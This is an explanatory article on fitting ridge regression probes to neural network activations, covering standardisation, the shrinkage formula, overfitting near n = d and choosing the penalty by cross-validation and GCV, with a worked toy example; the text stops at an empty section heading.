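# Cross-validated ridge probes with z-scored targets: reading quantities from neural network activations

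## What a ridge probe is and how it is used

A ridge probe is a linear regression that predicts a numerical property of an input, such as the latitude of a town or the year of a person's death, from the numbers a neural network computes while it processes that input. Researchers fit ridge probes to find out what information is available at a particular point inside a network. "Ridge" refers to a penalty on large regression weights. Researchers usually choose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, which means they try several strengths and keep the one that predicts best on data left out of the fit. Many also rescale the property to mean 0 and variance 1 before fitting. The score is R² on held-out items, which is 1 when every prediction is exact, 0 when the probe does as well as guessing the mean, and negative when it does worse.

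### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A neural network is a calculation with many constants that are adjusted during training. A language model is a network that takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts the next token. The calculation runs in layers, and after each layer the network has a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. The network's design fixes the length of this list, d, so *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) treats an activation as a vector in d-dimensional space. In current language models, d is in the thousands. A single entry often responds to several unrelated things, so it seldom corresponds to anything a person would name. This is one reason to read all d numbers together.

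Most language models are transformers, and in a transformer the natural place to take an activation is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as a shared channel from which every layer reads and to which it writes. Each layer adds two things to the vector at a token position: the output of attention, which brings in information from other positions, and the output of a small network called a multilayer perceptron, which works on each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling,

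h(layer 10) = h(layer 9) + attention output + perceptron output.

After ten layers the vector is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything that ten layers have added to it.

The choice of token position matters as much as the choice of layer. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, fed the names of places and historical figures to two language models and took the activation at the last token of each name. One of the models, Pythia-2.8B, splits 97% of the names into more than one token, with a median of three. At layer 0, before any attention, the last token's vector holds only the end of such a name. Attention in later layers has to bring the rest of the name to that position before the activation there can identify the place or person.

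### The probe and the procedure

Given an activation h with entries h₁ to h_d, a linear probe predicts

ŷ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b,

where the weights w and the constant b come from fitting the formula to examples with known answers. The network stays frozen throughout: fitting changes the probe's weights and leaves every constant in the network alone. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers placed at many locations at once.

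Suppose a researcher wants to know whether latitude can be read from the activations at layer 10 of a network. She chooses n = 12 towns with known latitudes, runs each town's name through the network, and stores the activation vector at the last token. This gives a matrix with n rows and d columns, where d is the number of entries in each vector. The invented data below use d = 2 and round numbers so that the calculations can be checked by hand.

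| Town | First number | Second number | Latitude | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 26 | fitting, fold 1 |
| B | 2 | 30 | 38 | fitting, fold 1 |
| C | 6 | 10 | 42 | fitting, fold 1 |
| D | 6 | 30 | 54 | fitting, fold 1 |
| E | 2 | 10 | 38 | fitting, fold 2 |
| F | 2 | 30 | 26 | fitting, fold 2 |
| G | 6 | 10 | 42 | fitting, fold 2 |
| H | 6 | 30 | 54 | fitting, fold 2 |
| I | 6 | 20 | 52 | test |
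| J | 2 | 30 | 36 | test |
| K | 4 | 30 | 46 | test |
| L | 2 | 10 | 26 | test |

She splits the data before doing anything else. Towns I to L go aside until the end.

Next she standardises each quantity by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Over towns A to H, the first number has mean 4 and standard deviation 2, the second has mean 20 and standard deviation 10, and latitude has mean 40 and standard deviation 10. Town D becomes (+1, +1) with target +1.4. She converts the test towns with the same six figures, because using their own means and standard deviations would leak information about the test set into the fit. Standardising the activations matters because the penalty applies equally to all weights. A column that ranges from 10 to 30 needs a smaller weight than one that ranges from 2 to 6 to have the same effect on the prediction, so without standardising it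 would be penalised less.

She then fits the probe for several values of λ, which sets how strongly the penalty shrinks the weights. For each λ, she fits on towns A to D and predicts E to H, then swaps the two folds. Strictly, she should recompute the scaling inside each fold, but these two folds have identical means and standard deviations, so nothing would change. The average squared errors, in standardised units, are 0.53 for λ = 0.1, 0.50 for λ = 1, 0.70 for λ = 10 and 0.95 for λ = 100. Predicting the mean every time would give 1.00. She picks λ = 1 and refits on all eight towns. The weights are 0.71 and 0.27; with no penalty they would have been 0.80 and 0.30.

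She then opens the test set for the first time. Converted back to degrees, the predictions for towns I to L are 47.1, 35.6, 42.7 and 30.2, against true latitudes of 52, 36, 46 and 26. The squared errors sum to 53. Guessing 40 for every town would give a sum of 392. The held-out R² is 1 − 53/392, or 0.86.

Finally, she repeats the procedure at each of the other layers, with the same towns and the same split, and plots R² against depth. If she then reports the highest test score across layers, she has used the test set to choose the layer, and the score is biased upward. Barenholtz avoided this by choosing the layer on validation data within the training set. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026), which fits ridge models from language-model features to brain recordings, does the same for every setting it tunes, including the penalty. When data are scarce, she can use each part of the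 data in turn as the test set and choose λ afresh within the rest, which is called nested cross-validation.

A real study differs mostly in size. Barenholtz used 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, activations of up to 4,096 numbers, ten layers per model and 29 candidate values of λ between 0.01 and 100,000. He fitted the probes and chose λ with RidgeCV, a standard scikit-learn routine.

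### Why a regression, and why a linear one

A classifier is poorly suited to reading latitude because it ignores the order of the values and the distances between them. The researcher would have to divide latitude into bands, and a miss by one band would count the same as a miss by ten. For a yes/no property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, a classifier is the obvious tool, but ridge regression can also be used. *Excess Separability* (2026), a method for detecting whether a model met benchmark questions during training, codes yes as +1 and no as −1 and fits a ridge regression, because the fitted values are then a linear function of the labels.

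A linear probe measures how well a weighted sum can pick out the information in a layer, though a more flexible probe would usually predict better. As Alain and Bengio point out, a layer computes its output from the layer before, so it can lose information about the input but cannot add any. Yet when they fitted linear classifiers at successive depths of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the error on unseen images fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. The error fell because the later layers hold the information in a form that a weighted sum can use, not because they hold more of it.

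A flexible probe makes that measurement harder to interpret, because the probe can compute part of the answer itself. A large enough neural network used as a probe may learn to look up a town's latitude from the spelling of its name, whether or not the probed network has computed it. Barez and colleagues distinguish a property that can be computed from an activation from one that the activation encodes, and recommend the simplest probe that works. Neuroscientists have a similar concern. *Brain2GAN*, a study of visual cortex, rejects nonlinear mappings between features and neural responses on the grounds that they would change the representations being compared.

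Because of this restriction, a linear probe can miss information that the activations contain, so a low score is poor evidence that the information is absent. Lee and colleagues list studies in which language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle. No weighted sum of a circle's coordinates rises steadily from Monday to Sunday, so a probe for the day's number would do badly even though the activations distinguish the days. How the target is defined can matter just as much. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for "black stone or white stone" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone or your stone" reached 99%.

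Even a linear probe can be flexible enough to overfit. With 4,096 weights and a few hundred towns, an unpenalised probe can typically fit the training latitudes exactly, even if they are shuffled among the towns. The procedure therefore needs a penalty and a test set.

### Where the parts come from

Arthur Hoerl suggested the ridge penalty in 1962, and Hoerl and Kennard worked out the theory in *Ridge Regression* (1970). They wanted to handle correlated predictors, which are common in measurements from chemical processes. When predictors are correlated, ordinary least squares cannot reliably separate their effects, and it tends to produce very large weights that depend heavily on the particular sample. Hoerl and Kennard added a small positive number to each diagonal entry of the matrix that least squares has to invert. This biases the weights slightly towards zero but makes them much less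 variable, and they proved that some positive amount always brings the weights closer, on average, to their true values. The name comes from a resemblance to the mathematics of quadratic response surfaces. The method suits activations well because their entries are numerous and correlated.

Hoerl and Kennard recommended choosing the penalty λ by plotting the weights against it and using judgement. They doubted that anyone could construct a clear-cut automatic rule for picking one value. Cross-validation, which chooses λ by the error on left-out folds, is such a rule, at least in practice, and has largely replaced the plot.

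Much of the procedure comes from brain research. Gallant Lab's *Overview of the Voxelwise Encoding Model (VEM) framework* explains that an encoding model predicts activity in some part of the brain from features of what a person sees or hears. These features often outnumber the stimuli, and *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps* describes a linear function with a ridge penalty as the common choice. Once neural networks became good at processing images and sound, researchers could use their activations as the features. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* reports ridge fits from model activations to brain-scan responses for 165 sounds. This kind of study uses the same regression as a ridge probe, except that the target is a brain response instead of a fact about the input.

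The word "probe" in its present sense goes back to Alain and Bengio, who studied classifiers for image categories. Predicting numbers from a model's vectors is slightly older. Barenholtz cites work from 2015 that regressed the coordinates, population and GDP of countries and cities on word vectors.

### What "standard" means here

People call this procedure standard, and many groups do something close to it, but no document codifies it. Barez and colleagues list six methodological standards for probing research, including control tasks, simple probes and tests across random seeds, but none concerns the penalty or the scaling. In the neighbouring field of brain encoding, the software library *LITcoder* (2025) was built partly because research groups' design choices differ so much that their results are hard to compare.

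Papers differ in how they scale the data. *Excess Separability* standardises the activations but not the ±1 labels. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) standardises features and targets, using statistics from the fitting data only, and picks a separate penalty for each target from 20 values by five-fold cross-validation. The fits in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* subtract each feature's mean without dividing by its standard deviation, and search 81 penalties from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁴⁰. *Fractional ridge regression* z-scores the brain responses, which are its targets. *Encoding of Natural Sounds at Multiple Spectral and Temporal Resolutions* z-scores both features and targets because the energy of natural sounds varies in scale across frequencies, so the weights would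 not be comparable without rescaling. It adds that rescaling doesn't change which relations a linear model can express, but does change the weights that ridge regression finds.

The penalty varies just as much. *Decoding and encoding models reveal the role of mental simulation* fixes it at 100, following an earlier study, rather than tuning it. Some work deliberately omits the penalty. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026), which probes a model of chemical structures, treats ridge as better for prediction but uses ordinary regression for its main analysis, because there the fitted weights also serve as a direction for steering the model. Two papers can therefore both report "the R² of a linear probe" but compute it in noticeably different ways.

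### Decoded, represented, used

A high held-out R² invites three conclusions of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that the target can be decoded, meaning that a ridge probe can predict it from the activations of unseen items. If the train-test split was clean, the score supports this claim directly, but only for the model, layer, token position and set of items tested. Lee and colleagues argue that claims about linear representation are not well defined until someone specifies these things.

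A stronger conclusion is that the network represents the target, meaning that it contains something like a map or a timeline. Barenholtz observes that much of the literature infers this directly from successful decoding, and objects that there is a more ordinary explanation. Towns in the same region share vocabulary about language, food and weather, which is enough for a network trained on text to give them similar activations. Probes can decode much of the same information from fixed word vectors, which record only which words tend to occur together. The disagreement is partly about terminology, because "represents" has no settled meaning. Barez and colleagues, for example, reserve the term "feature" for a structure that both predicts a concept and causally affects the network's behaviour related to that concept.

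The remaining conclusion, that the network uses the target, is a causal claim. It means that later layers use the information and that the output would change without it. No probe score can show this, however high. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, written for a course on interpretability, gives the example of a probe that recovers the number of vowels in a sentence with 95% accuracy. The model probably doesn't use that number. Testing whether it does requires an intervention, which means changing the activation while the network is running and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

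The Bau Lab tutorial also describes the reverse case, in which the probe fails and the intervention succeeds. A network can depend on information that it stores in a form no weighted sum can recover. Decoding therefore need not be established before the other two claims.

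## How the ridge penalty changes the fit

In the town example, a penalty of λ = 1 cut both of the probe's weights by a ninth, from 0.80 and 0.30 to 0.71 and 0.27. Real activations have thousands of correlated entries, and ridge regression barely shrinks the weights on some combinations of entries while shrinking others almost to zero. A short formula gives the size of each cut. It also explains why unpenalised probes fail when d is large, and why the same λ can shrink the weights slightly at one layer and heavily at another.

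### The formula

Let X be the n × d matrix of activations, and let y hold the n target values. Ridge regression finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

‖y − Xw − b‖² + λ‖w‖²,

where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared entries. The first term is the squared error on the fitting data, and the second grows with the weights. Setting λ = 0 gives the OLS probe. As λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and every prediction moves towards b.

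The penalty does not apply to the constant b. If it did, or if the model had no constant, a strong penalty would pull predictions towards zero instead of the average target, so a probe of death years would be pulled towards the year 0. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, note that fitting an unpenalised constant gives the same answer as subtracting the means from X and y, fitting without a constant, and adding the means back afterwards. They also examine a case where the constant was left out. Kelly and colleagues (2024) had reported that a ridge model with thousands of features and no constant could time the stock market. Guo and colleagues traced this success to features with non-zero means, which let the model reproduce the average past return. When they centred the features, the forecasting power disappeared.

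From here on, X and y have their means subtracted. At the minimum the derivative with respect to w is zero, so

Xᵀ(y − Xw) = λw,

and solving for w gives the ridge formula:

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

XᵀX is a d × d matrix. When d exceeds n, it has no inverse, so OLS has no unique solution. Adding any positive λ to the matrix's diagonal makes it invertible.

The same derivative equation yields a cheaper formula for wide activations. It implies that w is a weighted sum of the rows of X, which are the training activations. Writing w = Xᵀa and solving for a gives

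w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y.

This version requires inverting an n × n matrix, which for 500 towns and 4,096 activation entries is 500 × 500 instead of 4,096 × 4,096. Stark and Steinberger (2025) point out in *Implicit vs. Explicit Regularization for High-Dimensional Gradient Descent* that, with the better choice of formula, the number of operations grows as n × d × the smaller of n and d. The formula also implies that a ridge probe gives no weight to any direction along which the training items do not vary.

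### Shrinkage along the principal directions

The individual cuts become visible after a change of coordinates. The principal directions of a set of activations are the perpendicular directions found by taking the one along which the activations vary most, then the one with the most remaining variation, and so on. The singular value decomposition finds them by writing

X = USVᵀ.

Each column vᵢ of V is a principal direction. The matching column uᵢ of U holds the items' positions along vᵢ, rescaled to length one. The singular value sᵢ, on the diagonal of S, is the length of that column before rescaling, so sᵢ² equals n times the variance of the activations along vᵢ.

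In these coordinates XᵀX is diagonal, so the ridge formula splits into separate equations. The weight along vᵢ is

sᵢ(uᵢᵀy) / (sᵢ² + λ).

With λ = 0 this becomes (uᵢᵀy)/sᵢ, the OLS weight. Dividing one by the other gives the shrinkage factor:

ridge weight = OLS weight × sᵢ² / (sᵢ² + λ).

This agrees with the town example, which had eight towns for fitting and two uncorrelated columns of variance 1, so s² was 8 in both directions and the factor was 8/9.

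Suppose n = 1,000 and λ = 100. Along a direction of variance 4, s² is 4,000 and the factor is 4,000/4,100, so the probe keeps 98% of the OLS weight. Along a direction of variance 0.001, s² is 1 and the factor is 1/101, so the probe keeps 1%. It keeps half the weight where s² equals λ, which here is at a variance of 0.1. Ridge regression therefore works best when the target varies mainly along directions in which the activations vary a lot. If a network stores latitude in a low-variance direction, a strong penalty will shrink the weight the probe needs to read it.

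The penalty shrinks w more in some directions than in others, so it also changes w's overall direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B this can bring a probe closer to the direction that works in interventions.

The sum of the shrinkage factors is the probe's effective degrees of freedom, the number of weights that can in practice vary freely to fit the data. Suppose 1,000 items span 999 directions: 10 with variance 4, 90 with variance 0.1 and 899 with variance 0.001. OLS has 999 degrees of freedom and fits any target exactly, even random numbers. With λ = 100, the three groups contribute 9.8, 45 and 8.9, for a total of about 64, and the ridge probe would reach an in-sample R² of only about 0.10 on random numbers. Guo and colleagues add one for the constant. In their example, a model with 1,000 features and an enormous penalty has about one effective degree of freedom,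 far fewer than the 16 of an unpenalised model with 15 features.

### Why a probe needs a penalty

An OLS probe can overfit even when the target is noise unrelated to the activations. With d = 4,096 and n = 8,000, its expected in-sample R² is 0.51. Fitting the constant removes one dimension, so the noise is a random vector in 7,999 dimensions. The probe can reproduce the part of that vector that lies in a 4,096-dimensional subspace, which on average holds 4,096/7,999 of the variance.

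The fitted weights only increase the error on new items. For Gaussian features, they add squared error equal to the noise variance times d/(n − d − 1), a factor of 1.05 here even with nearly two items per weight. The total squared error is therefore 2.05 times that of guessing the mean, and the held-out R² is about −1.05.

The table gives approximate expected values at other sample sizes for 4,096 independent Gaussian features of equal variance. In the last two columns, half of the target's variance comes from a linear signal spread evenly over the features and half from noise, so a perfect probe would score 0.50.

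| Items (n) | OLS on noise, in-sample R² | OLS on noise, held-out R² | OLS on half signal, held-out R² | Ridge on half signal, held-out R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.23 | 0.11 |
| 4,000 | 1.00 | −42 | about −20 | 0.19 |
| 4,200 | 0.98 | −40 | about −20 | 0.19 |
| 8,000 | 0.51 | −1.05 | −0.02 | 0.29 |
| 16,000 | 0.26 | −0.34 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

The OLS error peaks where n is close to d, so going from 2,000 items to 4,000 makes the OLS probe far worse. Small singular values cause this. If the noise has variance σ², the OLS weight along a principal direction with singular value s has variance σ²/s². The true variance of the activations is 1 in every direction, but the smallest variance in the training sample is about 0.08 with 8,000 items and about 0.00016 with 4,200. Dividing by these tiny values gives the probe huge weights. New items still have variance 1 along the same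 directions, so the probe makes huge errors on them.

When n is below d, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data exactly. Software usually returns the smallest set, which is also what ridge regression approaches as λ goes to zero. Fewer items impose fewer constraints, so as n falls further, the smallest exact solution shrinks and the error comes down again from its peak.

A penalty removes the peak because it limits what noise can do in any one direction. The variance of the ridge weight is

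σ²s² / (s² + λ)²,

which never exceeds σ²/(4λ), however small s becomes. The price is bias, because the probe also shrinks weights that it ought to keep. If the true weight along a direction is β, the sum of variance and squared bias is smallest at

λ = σ²/β².

The best penalty is therefore large when the target is noisy and the true weights are small. It does not depend on s, so a single λ suits every direction if the true weights are all about the same size. Stark and Steinberger study this case, with a total squared signal weight of τ² spread evenly over d directions, so β² is τ²/d and the best λ is dσ²/τ². In the table σ² equals τ², so the last column uses λ = 4,096 throughout. Its R² rises steadily with n, without a dip near n = d. In a real study σ² and β are unknown, so we have to choose λ by cross-validation.

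For pure noise, β is zero and the best λ is infinite, so the probe should always predict the mean. Guo and colleagues prove this for large samples and found the same pattern in stock returns. They used between 2 and 12,000 features to predict returns from windows of 12, 60 and 120 months. In each case, the unpenalised model's error peaked when the number of features equalled the number of months, then fell as they added more features. The error never dropped below that of the historical average, so its fall was not evidence that the larger models had picked up a signal. Likewise, an improvement in a probe's score from −42 to −0.95 shows only that the probe overfits less.

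Real activations are neither Gaussian nor equally variable in all directions, so the figures in the table will not carry over exactly, but the failure does occur in practice. Vakalis (2026), in *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, studied world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will change when an agent acts. One of them, a version of TD-MPC2 with 19 million parameters, describes the state of a simulated robot with 768 numbers. In a pilot, unpenalised probes on these numbers gave strongly negative R² for some of the target quantities. Vakalis then standardised the features and chose λ by its error on a held-out part of the fitting data. Vakalis wanted to compare world models through their probes, and without a penalty the comparison would partly have measured how much each probe overfitted.

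Overfitting can also be too mild to notice without a comparison. Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, asked the language model Qwen3-4B how often a letter occurred in a sequence of 256 letters, and fitted probes to read the count from its activations. They rounded each prediction to a whole number before scoring it. After the first layer, unpenalised probes were right 63.3% of the time on held-out prompts. The best penalised probes were right 67.1% of the time, with weights about a third smaller. The 67.1% is slightly too high because they chose λ to maximise accuracy on the same held-out prompts.

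Stronger penalties made these probes worse. Among the probes that reached 50% accuracy, the shortest weight vectors were about half as long as the best probe's. Shaffy and colleagues argue that activations for neighbouring counts lie close together, so a probe needs large weights to tell 91 from 92. The result also fits the formula for the best λ, because there is little noise when the target is an exact property of the prompt, as a count is, and the true weights are large.

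### The units of λ

The effect of a value such as λ = 100 depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation is ten times larger, the probe can make the same predictions with weights a tenth of the size, which reduces the penalty to a hundredth. In the shrinkage factor, s² is 100 times larger while λ stays the same. For example, with n = 1,000 and λ = 100, if a direction's variance rises from 0.001 to 0.1, the probe keeps 50% of the OLS weight along that direction instead of 1%.

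Ridge shrinkage can distort a plot of R² against depth, because activations in the residual stream often grow from layer to layer. Suppose that at layer 5 the target lies exactly along one principal direction of variance 0.01, and that layer 25 contains the same activations multiplied by ten. A linear probe could read the target equally well from both. With n = 1,000 and λ = 100, the layer-5 probe keeps only 9% of the weight it needs, and its R² is 0.17. The layer-25 probe keeps 91%, and its R² is 0.99. Plotted against depth, these scores would suggest that the network computes the target gradually. With a noisy target, R² can instead appear to fall with depth, because a λ that suits the early layers is too weak for the later ones, whose probes then overfit.

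To avoid this, a researcher can choose λ separately at each layer from a wide enough range, or tie it to the scale of the activations. Shaffy and colleagues did both. They expressed λ as a multiple of the largest variance along any direction at that layer, and searched multiples from 10⁻¹² to 10⁴ as well as zero. They chose the layer and the multiple together, and in all three repetitions they selected the first layer and a multiple of 10⁻⁷. At that setting, a direction with a ten-millionth of the largest variance still keeps half its weight. Barenholtz tuned λ for each probe and used a wider range for transformer activations than in some of his other searches, which stop at 1,000.

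The scale of λ also depends on whether the squared error is averaged or summed over the n items. Many papers average it, while others, and scikit-learn's ridge routine, sum it. When n is 1,000, a λ of 0.1 on the averaged error is equivalent to a λ of 100 on the summed error, so copying λ from one paper into another paper's software can make it wrong by a factor of a thousand.

This matters when a researcher tunes λ on part of the data and then refits on more. *RAPTOR* (2026), a method for fitting penalised yes/no classifiers to activations, multiplies the chosen λ by the ratio of the old sample size to the new one. If the loss is an average, this keeps the penalty on the summed loss constant. Shaffy and colleagues instead kept λ at the same multiple of the largest variance, so when they refitted on a third more data, the penalty on the summed error also rose by about a third. For ridge regression,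 the formula λ = σ²/β² implies that the best penalty on the summed error does not depend on n, which supports *RAPTOR*'s approach. A difference of a third seldom matters much, but someone who kept the multiple fixed after tuning on 500 items and refitted on 50,000 would make the penalty a hundred times too strong.

### Standardising the activations

In the town example, standardising stopped the penalty from favouring the column with the larger numbers. In terms of the original activations, it replaces the penalty λ‖w‖² with

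λ(σ₁²w₁² + σ₂²w₂² + … + σ_d²w_d²),

where σⱼ is now the standard deviation of entry j.

If two uncorrelated entries have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, again with n = 1,000 and λ = 100, a probe fitted without standardising keeps 99.9% of its OLS weight on the first and 9% on the second. After standardising, it keeps 91% on both. Language model activations often have a few entries with far larger values than the rest, and without standardising, the penalty would barely shrink the weights on those entries. Standardising also gives every layer the same total variance, which corrects for the growth in activations with depth and makes a given λ more comparable between layers. *RAPTOR* standardises at every layer.

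Standardising helps when a low-variance entry carries the target, because the probe can now use it. If the entry contains mostly rounding error from the network's low-precision arithmetic, standardising scales that error up to the size of a real signal and removes most of the penalty that limited its effect. An entry that is almost constant in the training data is especially risky, because a slightly unusual value in a new item can be dozens of standard deviations from the mean.

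Standardising rescales each entry separately, so it doesn't change the correlations between entries. If two standardised entries have a correlation of 0.999, the variance is 1.999 along the direction of their sum and 0.001 along the direction of their difference. With the same n and λ, the probe keeps 95% of its weight along the first direction and 1% along the second. Standardised activations can therefore still have small singular values, and the probe still needs a penalty. An OLS probe fitted to more items than entries makes the same predictions with or without standardising, because its weights adjust to cancel the rescaling. If Vakalis had more items than the 768 entries in the pilot, the penalty must have eliminated the negative scores, and standardising only affected how the penalty acted.

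A compromise is to divide all activations at a layer by one common number. This removes the growth between layers but keeps the differences between entries. Tying λ to the variance of the whole layer, as Shaffy and colleagues did, has the same effect. This compromise is the better choice if one believes that an entry's size is related to its importance. That can't be determined mathematically, so a careful study would try both and report whether R² changes.

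### Other ways to limit the fit

Ridge regression is one of several methods that stop a probe from using every direction freely. Some of these methods amount to shrinking the OLS weights by different factors. The table compares the share of the OLS weight that remains when n = 1,000. The component method drops every direction with variance below 0.05, and gradient descent takes 50 steps of size 0.2 from zero.

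| Variance of the direction | OLS | Ridge, λ = 100 | Principal components | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 64% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 1% | 0% | 1% |

In principal component regression, the researcher keeps the k directions with the most variance and runs an ordinary regression on them. This is fast and easy to describe, but the cutoff is abrupt and doesn't depend on the target, so a direction just below it is dropped even if it predicts latitude perfectly.

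Some studies reduce the inputs to fewer components before fitting ridge. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, asked whether the change inside the model Llama-3.1-8B that rewrites a fact in English predicts the change needed in another language. They reduced their 4,096-entry vectors to 25, 50 or 100 components and then fitted ridge regressions without cross-validation, setting λ to 1% of the average eigenvalue of the reduced data. At the layer they edited, the best ridge R² was 0.036, for German. A small neural network and a nearest-neighbour method did no better, which Verma and colleagues take as strong evidence that little is predictable. I think the evidence is weaker than that, because all three methods used the same reduced vectors and would miss any signal in the discarded directions. Going from 50 to 100 components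 made hardly any difference, which is some reassurance, but they didn't test more than 100.

**Partial least squares** builds its components from directions that covary with the target, so it can pick up a useful direction that principal component regression would drop, and it usually needs fewer components. But because it uses the target to choose the components, it can overfit at that stage too. Its weights along some directions can also be larger than those of OLS.

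The lasso penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values instead of their squares, which sets many weights to exactly zero. It suits problems in which a few entries carry the information, but language models tend to spread information about a property over many entries. Among correlated entries, the lasso may keep one and drop the others more or less arbitrarily. A different sample can lead it to keep different entries, so the ones it keeps are a poor guide to where the network stores the property.

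**Early stopping.** Gradient descent on the ordinary squared error learns high-variance directions first. After t steps of size η from zero, the weight along a direction of variance v has reached

1 − (1 − ηv)ᵗ

of its OLS value. Stopping early therefore leaves the low-variance directions close to zero, much as a penalty does. The two correspond roughly when λ/n equals 1/(ηt), which is 0.1 in the table. A probe trained for a fixed number of steps with no stated penalty is in effect a penalised probe, and its R² depends on the step count in the way a ridge probe's R² depends on λ.

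When the signal is spread evenly over many directions, early stopping comes close to ridge regression but does not quite match it. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019) showed that, for such signals, stopping at the right moment gives an expected error at most 1.69 times that of the best ridge fit. Stark and Steinberger proved that, outside trivial cases, early stopping never reaches the ridge optimum. They also found that with a penalty at or above the optimal value, every further step reduces the error, so there is no reason to stop early. Both of their results can fail if the signal lies along the leading principal direction, as a probe's target may well do, and neither method then has a guaranteed advantage.

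## Choosing the penalty and testing the probe by cross-validation

One way to choose λ is to estimate the noise variance σ² and the total squared weight τ², then use the formula dσ²/τ². Stark and Steinberger construct such estimates and prove that in large samples the resulting fit predicts as well as ridge regression with the ideal penalty. This method also takes less computing than cross-validation. But the formula assumes the signal is evenly spread, which may not be true for a probe's target. Cross-validation doesn't need that assumption, because it measures how well the probe fitted with each λ predicts items left out of the fit.

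### K-fold selection

The researcher divides the training items into K folds of about equal size, usually five or ten. For each candidate λ she then does the following:

1. She sets fold 1 aside, computes means and standard deviations from the other folds, and standardises everything with them, including the target if she rescales it.
2. She fits the probe on the other folds and records its squared errors on fold 1.
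3. She repeats this with each of the other folds set aside, so that every item receives one prediction from a probe that never saw it.
4. She averages the squared errors over all items.

She keeps the λ with the lowest average and refits the probe with it on all the training items.

The number of folds matters because each probe trains on only part of the data. In the earlier table for 4,096 features, where half of the target's variance was signal, the ridge probe's R² was 0.11 with 2,000 items and 0.19 with 4,000. Two-fold cross-validation on 4,000 items would therefore give about 0.11 for a probe that reaches 0.19 when trained on all 4,000. With ten folds, each probe trains on 3,600 items, so the estimate is close to 0.19.

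### Leave-one-out and generalised cross-validation

In leave-one-out cross-validation, K equals n, so each probe trains on all items but one. This seems to require n fits for every λ, but for ridge regression a single fit is enough. A ridge probe's predictions on its own training items are weighted sums of their targets:

ŷ = Hy, with H = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ.

If the probe has a constant, every entry of H increases by 1/n. The diagonal entry hᵢᵢ, called the leverage of item i, is how much the prediction for that item changes when its own target rises by one.

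Suppose a probe fitted without item i predicts pᵢ for it. If the item's target had been exactly pᵢ, putting the item back would not change the fit, because the old weights already predict it perfectly and are still the best for all the others. So changing the target from yᵢ to pᵢ moves the full-data prediction from ŷᵢ to pᵢ. The prediction moves hᵢᵢ times as far as the target, which means that

pᵢ − ŷᵢ = hᵢᵢ(pᵢ − yᵢ).

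Rearranging gives the shortcut:

yᵢ − pᵢ = (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) / (1 − hᵢᵢ).

Each left-out residual is the ordinary residual divided by one minus the leverage. In the town example with λ = 1, each of the eight fitting towns has a leverage of 1/8 + 2/9, or 0.347. The probe predicts 35.6 for town F, whose latitude is 26, so the ordinary residual is −9.6. Dividing by 0.653 gives a left-out residual of −14.6. A probe fitted on the other seven towns predicts 40.6, which gives the same residual. The average squared left-out errors, in standardised units, are 0.68, 0.65, 0.85 and 1.22 for λ = 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, so leave-one-out also selects λ = 1. The shortcut keeps the scaling of the activations fixed instead of recomputing it for each left-out item, which makes almost no difference with hundreds of items.

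Generalised cross-validation, or GCV, replaces each leverage by the average leverage. The leverages add up to the effective degrees of freedom, including one for the constant, so

GCV(λ) = mean squared residual / (1 − degrees of freedom / n)².

In the town example, the two methods agree exactly because all the leverages are equal. In general, GCV corrects too little for items with above-average leverage, which lie far from the rest, and too much for the others.

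Both methods can work even when d is as large as n, although the ordinary residuals can then be close to zero. Shinkyu (2026) reviews and extends the proofs of this in *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression*. As n and d grow together, the largest gap between GCV(λ) and the true error on new items, over the whole range of candidate penalties, shrinks to zero. The λ that GCV selects is then as good, in the limit, as the best one in the range. Hastie and colleagues (2022) proved this for uncorrelated features and random weights, and Patil and colleagues (2021) for correlated features and fixed weights. Both groups assumed that the true relation is linear, while Shinkyu allows a nonlinear part whose mean square also shrinks to zero. With a small extra condition, the result also holds for leave-one-out.

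The proof also assumes that the items are independent draws from one distribution and that d/n approaches a constant other than 1. The features and the noise must have slightly more than four finite moments, which rules out very heavy tails. The variance of the features along every direction must stay between two positive constants. In simulations with 100 items and between 10 and 4,000 features, ridge regression predicted about as well with the λ chosen by GCV as with the best λ in hindsight.

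Activations violate some of these assumptions. Their variance is concentrated in a few directions and close to zero in many others, and tokens from the same document aren't independent. The uneven variance seems to do little harm in practice. *More Than a Toy* (2022) tested GCV on ridge regressions from the representations of large networks and found that it accurately predicted their error on new data, while more classical estimates failed. Dependence between items is a more serious problem because it affects every form of cross-validation.

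### Nested cross-validation

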